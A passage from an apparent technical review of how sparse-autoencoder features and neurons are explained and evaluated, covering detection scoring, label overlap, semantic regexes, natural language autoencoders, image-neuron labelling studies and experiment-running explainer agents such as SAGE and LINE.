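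The experts' average was probably also lower because the test didn't match what some of their explanations claimed. One feature in the table of faults anticipates words related to applications. The experts' explanation described this effect and scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. A scorer using the experts' explanation has to guess what Gemma was about to predict before judging whether the feature fires on a passage. EleutherAI noticed the same difficulty in 2024 with its feature for gendered pronouns.

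Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that any method's scores are limited because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence explanation. They call their evidence for this weak. The best scores did fall from about 92% for features with at least half their activation on one token to 77% for the most diffuse features. But the experts trailed Delphi by about 20 points on the first group and 17 on the second, so hard-to-explain features don't account for the gap.

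How much each cause contributed is unknown. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored Delphi's explanations, and may apply its own phrasing more easily. The experts were less than two points behind on the test of similarity in meaning, which doesn't require a language model to reason through the conditions. This supports the first reading only slightly, because that test agreed poorly with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. A better check would be to have people sort the same passages using both sets of explanations.

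A low detection score is poor evidence against a carefully qualified explanation. Selecting explanations by score can therefore favour simple wording over accuracy. A short script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both Delphi and the agent.

### When a claim can be checked

To check an explanation, a researcher first has to know which inputs it covers. Huang and colleagues made this precise by treating an explanation E as a set of strings, S(E). The claim that E explains a neuron then means that for every string q in the test:

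a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S(E)

where a(q) is the neuron's activation on q. The difficulty is in deciding what belongs to S(E). Their example is "years between 2000 and 2003". In English, "between" sometimes includes the end points and sometimes doesn't. If a neuron fires on all four years, the explanation has perfect recall on one reading and a recall of only 0.5 on the other. The set should also contain phrases such as "the year before 2002". Huang and colleagues chose the inclusive reading, tested a finite list of strings, and remarked that "the explanations often need their own explanations".

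Many of GPT-4's explanations are harder to check because they are ambiguous. One is "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". A test with "Paris" can't check this explanation, because it could be read as covering all locations or only those related to Shanghai, and so would fit whether or not the neuron fired. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly vague. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, so the precision and recall in their audit apply only to the parts of explanations that were clear enough to check.

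A label can also be clear and true but exclude very little, whether a person or a language model wrote it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. For example, 101 features were labelled "plural nouns".

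McCann measured how much a reader still doesn't know about which feature a label refers to. Let N be the number of features and n_a the number with label a. The remaining uncertainty, in bits, is:

H = Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

The labels left 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature was meant, equivalent to a choice among about seven features. This uncertainty would be 0 if every feature had its own label. The researchers often knew more than their labels conveyed. In separate notes, they recorded that some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages. Of the 70 features with such notes, 39 had a qualification such as "mostly" or "except".

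Two features can correctly share a label, since two layers may each have a feature that responds to plural nouns. Many features in this collection concern grammar, so a random sample might overlap less. McCann expects labels from language models to overlap at least as much, but did not test this. The overlap matters most when someone writes that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" for some task, since a reader can't tell which feature is meant. Detection doesn't reveal the problem, because it never compares features. McCann proposes showing the scorer text that activates one feature but not a similar one, and vice versa. On such pairs, a label that fits both features would score about 0.5.

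The reverse can also happen, when a description picks out its object well but goes on to make a claim that nobody has tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this argument about a method that Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model describes the internal state of a model at one layer and one token, and another tries to rebuild that state from the description. The measure of success is:

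1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the real state, ĥ is the rebuilt state, h̄ is the average state, and E is the average over many states. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and Anthropic's NLAs scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then interprets the state as the model's decision to soften bad news. The second model may need only the listed words to rebuild the state. If so, deleting the remark about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt state. The score therefore shows that the description identifies the state, but not that it correctly explains what the state does.

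Anthropic's measurements fit this account. Its researchers removed single claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing one on a related subject did more harm than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth. However, the trends were noisy, and all the claims concerned the input text, not the model's reasoning.

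Some of Anthropic's other results seem to count against the argument. Anthropic changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and steered the model with the resulting difference, and the model then ended a line of verse with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the words can be connected to what the model does. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence for this connection came from steering, not from the rebuilding score. That seems right, and they recommend a practical test based on it. A researcher edits one clause and rebuilds the state. If the state doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the clause. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

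The first half of this test also applies to explanations of features, although an NLA describes one state at one token and a feature explanation has to hold across many texts. The invented explanation of the "don't stop" feature ended with the claim that the feature "helps the model keep an encouraging tone". If deleting that claim hardly changes the scorer's predictions, a high detection score is no evidence for it.

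Šekrst and Geld also set conditions for accepting a description as an explanation. There must be a test that could refute the description and that the system producing it could not have adapted to during training. Claims about what a state does should appear in a separate field from the words that identify the state, and should be marked as hypotheses until they are tested. The more harm that acting on a mistake could do, the more testing is needed. These conditions are hardest to meet for hidden goals and deception, because there is often no independent way to find out what the model is doing, yet these are the cases where researchers would most like to use NLAs.

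Even a claim that passes a test has passed only under particular conditions. Zhang and Wang point out that an explanation's score depends on the chosen level of detail, the test text, the explainer and the scorer. Researchers can check an explanation directly only for artificial features, where they know the right answer in advance.

### What a template prevents

A program calculates the values in a template, so unless the program has a bug, the template can't contain an invented number or a vague phrase like "related to". Templates also distinguish between units better than short labels do. Two features for plural nouns would probably have different top tokens and firing rates, although these wouldn't show what each feature is for.

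But a reader can draw a false conclusion from true statistics. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily this happens with top-activating excerpts. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model, and looked at individual neurons, the entries in the list of numbers that represents each sentence in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, as in "On 16 June 2006", and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. A template built from any one collection would have been accurate, but each collection would have suggested a different concept. On average, people found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

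Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at random directions in BERT's internal state. Two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A coherent list of excerpts is therefore weak evidence that a direction has any meaning in the network. Korznikov and colleagues found the same with partly random SAEs.

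The likely reason is that BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close neighbours, so they resemble each other whatever the direction means. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region and has different sentences at the edge. A few unusual sentences can dominate the top-ten lists. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the others filled 48% of the places, and a question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. The effect persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers.

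The patterns reported also depended on who was looking. One person reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40. Some patterns were real, since some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's range in all four collections. The study used whole-sentence representations from an old model, so its percentages may not apply to SAE features, which respond to single tokens and are usually inactive.

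The simplest remedy is for the template to name its dataset and show results from more than one. The dataset's date also matters, because stored text that is older than a product can't show that a feature fires on the product's name.

Excerpts also don't show where a feature fails to fire. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that features with clear top excerpts can stop firing when the text is paraphrased. The paper studied TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active, so a feature near the cut-off can be displaced by others. The problem was concentrated in rare features.

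A true statistic is most misleading when it seems to confirm a concept that the reader already has in mind. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing a feature's activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, ranked features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

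The 100 highest-ranked features from each SAE showed an average difference of between 0.68 and 1.04, which counts as medium to large. A template could report these numbers correctly, and a reader might well conclude from them that the features represent reasoning.

To test this conclusion, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens, such as "Wait" and "Let" from reasoning text, into ordinary text. Across their 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, the insertions raised activation at least slightly in 45% to 90% of the features and strongly in 23% to 66%. They tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the one with the largest effect, which probably raises these figures somewhat.

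For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay". It also reworded reasoning text so that the feature should not activate. None of the 248 met Ma and colleagues' definition of a reasoning feature. The definition is strict because a feature must stay inactive on text that merely sounds like reasoning and keep firing when real reasoning is reworded. Gemini also had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a search that long might find them for many reasonable labels. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning may be spread over many features, which their tests of single features would miss.

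Inserting tokens doesn't require a language model to write or judge anything, so a program could add the result to a template as another slot. A reader who saw "also fires on 'Wait' in ordinary text" next to a high value of d would have reason to doubt the obvious conclusion.

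## Direct comparisons of restricted and free descriptions

A template can't name a category such as driving, and a language model that writes freely can add details the data don't support. Several groups have looked for a format that avoids both problems, and a few have compared restricted descriptions directly with free text. The results are hard to interpret because the prompt, the excerpts or the method of searching for the best description usually changes along with the format.

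*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough comparison for language models. A language model writes both the restricted and the free-text descriptions, but the restricted ones must follow a small grammar.

### The semantic regex language

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern for searching text for particular strings of characters. A semantic regex looks similar but can also refer to meanings. Boggust and colleagues designed the language of semantic regexes by reading thousands of features on Neuronpedia. Whenever they found a recurring pattern that the language couldn't describe, they added an element for it, and they stopped when the language covered every feature they had examined.

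| Element | Example | Text that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol: an exact string | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
| Lexeme: a word in any grammatical form | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field: anything in a category | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Context: a topic that the text must concern | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "a blue state", but not "blue skies" |

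Two elements side by side form a sequence, so `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` matches "colored yellow". A vertical bar means "or". A question mark makes the element before it optional, so `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

The invented free-text explanation of the "don't stop" feature was: the word "stop" in negative statements, expressing determination to carry on, which helps the model keep an encouraging tone. A language model could translate it as:

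`@{:context negative statements:}([:symbol stop:])`

Or, if it looked more closely at the excerpts, as:

`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

Both versions follow the grammar, but the one with the context also covers "never stop", on which the feature doesn't fire. In the earlier text with a hundred occurrences of "stop", its precision is 0.67, while the version with "don't" and "won't" has a precision of 1. Neither version includes the remark about tone, because the language has no element for a feature's effect on the output. The grammar therefore rules out unsupported claims about such effects, but the model could still put the claim about determination in a context slot.

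A language model fills every slot, so the grammar limits the form of mistakes but doesn't prevent them. One feature that Boggust and colleagues describe fires on the names of famous musicians, such as "Taylor Swift". Its semantic regex is `[:field musician:]`, which wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would also activate it strongly. A slot can also hold a phrase as vague as any free text, leaving it unclear which passages the description covers. In one worked example in the explainer's prompt, the highlighted passages concern deportation, asylum seekers and human rights workers, and the answer given is `[:field human rights legislation:]`.

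A sequence also doesn't show which word activates the feature. In another worked example, the feature fires on "the" in "three times the rate", but the answer describes the whole phrase as a number, then "times the", then an amount. A template with separate slots for the strongest token and the words before it would show which word the feature fires on.

### Accuracy compared with free text

Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer from three sets of SAEs, one for GPT-2 small and two of different sizes for Gemma 2 2B. They compared semantic regexes with two free-text methods that Neuronpedia also uses. One gives the explainer a column of tokens and activations, as OpenAI's method does, and the other gives it whole text with the activating tokens marked, as Paulo and colleagues do. GPT-4o mini wrote and judged all the descriptions. The table gives averages over the three sets of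 SAEs.

| Measure | Free text, column | Free text, marked | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Fuzzing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Semantic regexes beat the column method on clarity by a wide margin and roughly matched it on most other measures, so the paper's conclusion that they perform "on par" with natural language is fair for that method. But free text from marked excerpts did better than semantic regexes on detection, fuzzing, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness in all three sets.

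The statistical evidence is also narrower than the conclusion. Boggust and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one method's average could be worse than another's by more than a chosen margin, here 5%. Semantic regexes passed in five of the 18 combinations of measure and SAE set: clarity for all three sets, detection for GPT-2, and responsiveness for the larger Gemma SAEs. The detection result is close, since semantic regexes averaged 0.81 and marked text averaged 0.86, a difference about as large as the margin. A results page for the same project gives 0.81 and 0.88, a difference larger than the margin.

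The largest gap is in purity, at 0.19 for the smaller Gemma SAEs. This suggests that semantic regexes are often too narrow. Compared with free text, WeightLens's token lists also had good clarity and low purity.

Another possible cause is that the judge understood semantic regexes less well than English. GPT-4o mini was trained on a great deal of English but had only a short definition and a few examples of the semantic regex language, and Boggust and colleagues saw it misinterpret some elements. One prompt for the clarity test included an example with a "topic" element, which the language doesn't have. The researchers repeated the comparison on 520 GPT-2 features with the more capable GPT-4o as both explainer and judge. The gap between semantic regexes and marked text narrowed slightly on detection and fuzzing, stayed about the same on purity (0.13 before and 0.12 after) and widened on responsiveness.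 If the judge's poor grasp of the notation were the main cause, GPT-4o should have helped more.

The comparison held the features, the explaining model and most of the tests constant, but the methods differed in more than the language of their descriptions. The column method gave the explainer the five strongest excerpts, the marked-text method gave it 20, and the semantic regex method gave it ten. The marked-text method marked tokens above 60% of the feature's maximum activation, while the semantic regex method used a threshold of 30% and so included some weaker activations. The fuzzing test used the same two thresholds, so it was not identical for the two methods. The semantic regex prompt also required a short prose explanation before the regex, which gave the model a chance to reason in ordinary language first.

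On four of the six measures, the two free-text methods differed from each other by more than semantic regexes differed from marked text, so the prompt and the excerpts probably affect scores at least as much as the grammar does. A cleaner experiment would give the explainer the same marked excerpts each time and vary only whether it writes a sentence or a semantic regex.

### Length, repeatability and complexity

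The semantic regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for free text from marked excerpts and 55 for free text from the column. For a feature that fires on "54", the semantic regex was just `[:symbol 54:]`, while the free-text description also included "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events".

Some of this brevity comes from the instructions. The semantic regex prompt calls for the simplest and most concise pattern, while the marked-text prompt calls for an explanation that "thoroughly encapsulates" the patterns. The column method's worked examples are short phrases such as "phrases related to community", and its descriptions were also short. A researcher who only wants short descriptions can probably get them by changing the prompt.

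To measure repeatability, Boggust and colleagues described each of about 60 GPT-2 features five times, with a new random sample of activating excerpts each time. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, free text from the column 12.2%, and free text from marked excerpts never. This test counts only exact matches, so long sentences almost always count as different, even when the explainer has found the same pattern both times. A new sample usually changed the semantic regex too, though some of those changes may be trivial, because the language often allows several ways to describe one pattern. For example, the rules don't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit", and the explainer sometimes lists both spellings and sometimes only one.

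Identical wording helps researchers find features that have the same function. Two Gemma features in different layers both fire on "Advertisement". Their free-text descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", which a simple search would not connect. Their semantic regexes were both `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. But a match doesn't prove that two features are the same, as McCann's 101 features labelled "plural nouns" show. A format could score perfectly on repeatability by giving every feature the description `[:field word:]`. To rule this out, researchers would also have to measure how often two clearly different features receive the same semantic regex.

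A program can count the elements in a semantic regex, which gives a rough measure of how complex a feature is. `[:symbol left:]` has one element, while a pattern for "left" or "right" in the context of political affiliations has three. Boggust and colleagues counted the elements for 1,000 features per layer and found that the average rose in later layers, where fields became more common and lexemes less common. This matches other evidence that later layers represent more abstract ideas. But the count also depends on the explainer, since a model that fails to find a simple pattern may write a complicated one. For one highly polysemantic feature, the explainer wrote a long list of alternatives, including "by", "last", "then" and an opening bracket, all in the context of "syntax".

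### What readers understood

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether semantic regexes help people predict what a feature does. They recruited 24 AI experts from within their own organisation and chose 12 GPT-2 features. Each expert saw three features with a semantic regex and three others with free text from marked excerpts. For each description, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was:

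score = highest activation on the three phrases − activation on the near miss

A high score means the reader knew roughly where the feature starts and stops firing. Average scores were at least as high with the semantic regex as with free text for 9 of the 12 features.

Boggust and colleagues used only features for which both descriptions scored above 0.75 on detection, and they checked by hand that the descriptions were accurate. The study therefore compares how well people understand accurate descriptions. It doesn't measure how often each format is accurate, and its results may not apply to features that a model describes badly.

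The sample was also small, with about six experts for each description. If each feature were a coin toss between the two formats, semantic regexes would win on nine or more features about 7% of the time. The count also treats ties as wins for semantic regexes, which makes the result slightly weaker still. Boggust and colleagues say that they designed the study mainly to learn how people read the descriptions, and the individual cases are more informative than the total.

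One feature fires on forms of the phrase "expected to". The free-text description added that the phrase often indicates "anticipation or prediction regarding future events or outcomes". One expert took this as a condition and wrote a near miss about a man who does not know what the phrase "expected to" means. It activated the feature strongly, because the feature responds to the words regardless of how they are used. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, did not include the explanation that led to this mistake. Similarly, for a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", all the experts who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases, while one who read the free text took it to mean any time in the evening.

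The opposite happened with a feature that fires on days of the week within full sentences. Its semantic regex was `[:field days of the week:]`, and many experts who read it wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The free text described days of the week "indicating specific events", and experts who read that wrote longer phrases, which activated the feature more.

In both cases the free text added a detail about what the words are used for. This detail misled a reader about "expected to". It helped with days of the week, though perhaps only because it prompted people to write sentences. Neither description of the days included the real condition, that the day should appear within a sentence. A shorter description is better when the extra words are wrong or irrelevant, but worse when they supply context the feature needs. The grammar alone doesn't determine which is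 the case, since the explainer could have added a context to the semantic regex too.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues named the need for "specialized training" as a drawback of formal languages. The experts in the semantic regex study received only a short introduction and one example, and they asked for clarification about the free text more often than about the semantic regexes. But they all worked with language models, and many probably already knew ordinary regular expressions. Readers without that background might need more help.

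### Separate components and similar negatives

Another restriction is to divide an explanation into components. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* proposes this because ordinary explanations tend to miss that a feature may have several unrelated triggers, and it refines the explanations with an iterative, tree-based method. The vertical bar in a semantic regex has a similar purpose. For example, `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]` describes a feature with two triggers.

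Separate components are easier to correct than a sentence. Suppose a feature fires on passages about tennis and passages about tax, and the explanation has the components "tennis", "tax" and "golf". A researcher can measure the precision of each component separately:

precision of component k = (passages k covers on which the feature fires) / (all passages k covers)

The component "golf" has a precision of 0 and can be deleted without changing the rest. The recall of the whole explanation is the share of activating passages that at least one component covers, so recall below 1 means a component is missing. If the explanation were "sports and financial matters", a test could show that it is too broad, but not which part to remove.

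The paper also tests explanations on non-activating sentences that are similar to activating ones. It reports that the format and the tree-based explainer improved explanations, and that testing on the similar sentences exposed biases in existing methods. This combined improvement doesn't show how much the format contributes, since repeated refinement might also improve explanations written as ordinary sentences.

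The comparison of semantic regexes with free text would benefit from non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. Boggust and colleagues took their non-activating passages from other features, which is close to choosing them at random. The main advantage of a restricted language should be a clear boundary, and random passages hardly ever fall near it. The detection scores could therefore fail to reveal an advantage for semantic regexes, or fail to reveal that many of them are too broad.

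### Token tables and GPT-4's sentences

In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4's explanations with two baselines, run by Dan Mossing, that predict a neuron's activation from the current token alone. One looks the token up in a table, and the other calculates a prediction from the network's weights. Neither involves a language model, so they show how much of an explanation's score a plain list of tokens could match.

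The comparison also helped to find neurons that depend on context. According to OpenAI, Mossing found many non-trivial neurons this way, including some that respond to similes. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains "like" ten times, and a neuron fires only on the two that introduce a simile, as in "ran like the wind", and equally strongly on both. A token table has to give the same prediction for all ten, so its correlation with the real activations is only about 0.45. The sentence "the word 'like' in similes" could reach a correlation of 1 if the simulator applied it perfectly. When a sentence scores much higher than the table, the neuron probably depends on more than the current token.

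The reverse result, where the table scores higher, is harder to interpret. The neuron may simply respond to certain tokens, GPT-4's sentence may be wrong, or the simulator may have misapplied a correct sentence. Scoring both methods with the same formula on the same text controls for differences in the test, but not for the simulator's mistakes.

### Labels, formulas and free text for image models

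*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used human raters to compare restricted labels with free text for image models. Earlier studies of this kind had tested only recall. This study scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept over 50,000 images, so a description also lost points for covering images that did not activate the neuron.

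Having people label every image would have cost about $600 for each description. A small random sample would be useless for most concepts. If lizards appear in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none. Oikarinen and colleagues solved this with importance sampling, which shows raters the informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Let ā_i be the neuron's activation on image i and c̄_i the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is the average of ā_i c̄_i over all N images. If each draw picks image i with probability q_i, an estimate from n draws is:

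r ≈ (1/n) Σ ā_i c̄_i / (N q_i)

The estimate is most accurate when q_i is large for images where the product ā_i c̄_i is far from zero. The researchers don't know c̄_i before the raters have seen the images, so they approximate it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 30.

Raters also made mistakes on about 13% of the images. For a rare concept, most "yes" votes could then be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to turn the votes into a probability. If a concept is present in 1% of images and two raters both say that it is in a particular picture, the probability that they are right is:

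(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

If the starting probability based on SigLIP's prediction were 50% instead of 1%, the same two votes would raise it to 98%. Using these predictions cut the number of votes needed to about a fifth. The study cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without these methods.

The raters judged five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Three of the methods choose a single label from a list:

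- **Linear Explanations** normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it could use only one.
- **CLIP-Dissect** finds a matching label with the help of CLIP, a model that links images and text.
- **INVERT** picks the label that best separates the images on which the neuron fires strongly from the rest.

The other two, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, use a language model to write free-form descriptions. MAIA can also edit images and generate new ones to test hypotheses.

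| Method | Format | ResNet-50, votes only | ResNet-50, votes and SigLIP | ViT, votes only | ViT, votes and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | One label | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | One label | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| INVERT | One label | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Free text | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | Free text | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

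Linear Explanations, using a single label from a list, scored best in every column. But INVERT also uses single labels, and on average it did no better than free text, so the format alone can't explain the advantage of Linear Explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. They add that the quality of the free-text descriptions varied more from neuron to neuron.

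Linear Explanations may also have benefited because this version chooses its labels with SigLIP, and the scores in two of the columns rely partly on SigLIP's guesses. When only the raters' votes were counted, its lead over Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50 shrank from 0.045 to 0.02, not much more than the uncertainty in each score. Its lead over both free-text methods on the ViT remained clear. Oikarinen and Weng had also helped develop three of the five methods, including the two with the highest average scores.

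Oikarinen and colleagues did not have raters judge logical formulas, because this requires separate votes for every concept in a formula and so costs more. They tested formulas only in an automated comparison in which SigLIP supplied all the labels. This comparison is still useful because it includes single-label and longer versions of the same methods. The two versions use roughly the same concepts and choose them in roughly the same way, so they differ mainly in the longer version's richer grammar.

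| Method | ResNet-50, one label | ResNet-50, combination | ViT, one label | ViT, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with annotated images, then Mu and Andreas's formulas | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| INVERT, then INVERT's formulas | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Linear Explanations from class labels, then weighted sums | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Formulas usually helped a little, but INVERT's did worse than its single labels on the ViT. Weighted sums helped more, probably because correlation is higher when the predicted strengths are right. The formula "dog OR cat" predicts the same activation for both animals, while "3 × dog + 2 × cat" predicts a weaker response to cats. In the same automated test, the free-text methods scored between 0.10 and 0.15, so Mu and Andreas's formulas were no better than free text on ResNet-50 and clearly worse on the ViT. This is partly because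 their list of concepts lacks the animal species that late neurons in these classifiers often respond to. Their formulas also require a map of activations over the picture, which isn't available for the ViT neurons.

The results might differ for other units and readers. Oikarinen and colleagues looked only at late layers, and they expect free text to do better on SAE features, whose strongest activations are more representative of the rest. Their raters were not experts, which may favour simple labels over descriptions that require specialist knowledge. They also replaced the language models in both free-text methods with newer ones. Even with the newer models, MAIA produced no description on its first attempt for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the 100 ViT neurons, and its descriptions cost $65 and $116 for the two sets, respectively.

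## Testing and revising free text against the network

Researchers can leave the language of explanations unrestricted and check each explanation against the network before relying on it. Some methods run experiments on one unit at a time. Others use the results of many experiments, or older explanations, to train a better explainer. The methods use different evidence to judge whether an explanation is right, and each tends to miss errors that its evidence doesn't reveal.

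### Agents that run experiments

In *SAGE*, GPT-5 both explains a feature and tests its own explanations. The procedure for one feature is:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten top-activating excerpts and writes four hypotheses. At least one has to concern text on which the feature should stay silent.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a short text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
3. A program runs the text through the model and records the feature's activation.
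4. GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis if the activation is as strong as predicted, and rejects it if repeated tests fail. After a partial match it rewrites the hypothesis. If the result contradicts the prediction outright, it can keep the hypothesis and try a different text.
5. When every hypothesis has passed or failed, or the turns run out, GPT-5 reviews the evidence. It can ask for more tests up to three times, then combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation.

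In a single pass, GPT-5 explained one feature in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found zero activation on both, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Excerpts full of "can't" would fit either explanation, so reading them more closely could not have shown which was right. Another feature had an explanation about locks in multithreaded code. SAGE confirmed this in Python, C++ and Java, and found that "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate the feature.

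The evaluation covered ten random features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the explanation, whose peak activation exceeds half the highest value in the original excerpts. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on unseen passages with high, medium and low activation. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 for the single pass to 0.59 for SAGE, and predictive accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.71. The agent's own procedure involves writing text that activates the feature, so the gain in predictive accuracy is probably the better guide to how well its explanations fit ordinary text.

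The experiments use many tokens. SAGE uses about 26,500 per turn, roughly eleven times the average prompt that Lee and colleagues measured for OpenAI's column format, and a feature can need several turns. The resulting explanations can also be hard to read. One for a Gemma feature begins "Expository-definition scaffolding". Experiments don't guarantee a better score either. The agent in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison roughly matched one-pass explanations but did not beat them.

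### Searching for a higher score

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop for vision models, with pictures instead of sentences. It starts with the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measures the neuron's activation on 50 photographs of each class, then puts the five best names and five random ones on a scoreboard. Llama 3.1 8B reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's mean activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept to summarise the three highest-scoring ones. The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's explanation.

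For one neuron, the scoreboard began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search ended at "weightlifting". The summary step suggested "table-based exercise", which scored lower. Across all the neurons tested, the language model supplied the winning label only 25% of the time on average, and the other winning labels were ImageNet class names.

On the CoSy benchmark, LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, which picks labels from a list, and 0.76 for the free-text method Describe-and-Dissect. But CoSy tests whether generated pictures of a concept activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. This is close to LINE's objective, and LINE and CoSy used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

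The team therefore added a test that used real photographs instead of generated pictures. It measured the correlation between a neuron's activations on the photographs and a separate model's estimates of how well each photograph matched the label. The averages were low for every method, at 0.047 for LINE, 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. A software bug had affected Describe-and-Dissect on two of the six networks. On the other four, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.058 and LINE 0.056. The search clearly finds concepts that activate a neuron, but there is little evidence that they describe the neuron's whole range of activations better than one-pass free text does.

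Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited objects out of photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the matching neuron's activation close to zero, although the editing tool sometimes failed to remove the object or left traces that could affect the result. Generating images takes 88% of LINE's computing time. The method also depends on what the generator can draw, and for a polysemantic neuron the search may explore only one theme.

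*NeuronScope* groups a neuron's triggers by meaning and searches for an explanation of each group separately. A language model revises each explanation using the earlier versions and their simulation scores. In four layers of each of three models, this revision raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The gains levelled off after about five rounds. The main comparison, with the same system without revision, uses the same kind of score that guided the revision, so it does not establish whether a different test would also show an improvement.

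### Training an explainer on activations

These agents start from scratch with every unit. *SAEExplainer* uses experiments to train an explainer model that can then explain a feature in one pass, without reading any excerpts. It adds the feature's decoder direction to the explainer's internal state at a placeholder in the prompt, and the explainer writes a description. The explainer is a version of the model under study, so the direction has the right size and format.

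The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes six candidate explanations for each of several thousand other features. A second model writes four texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation on any of them:

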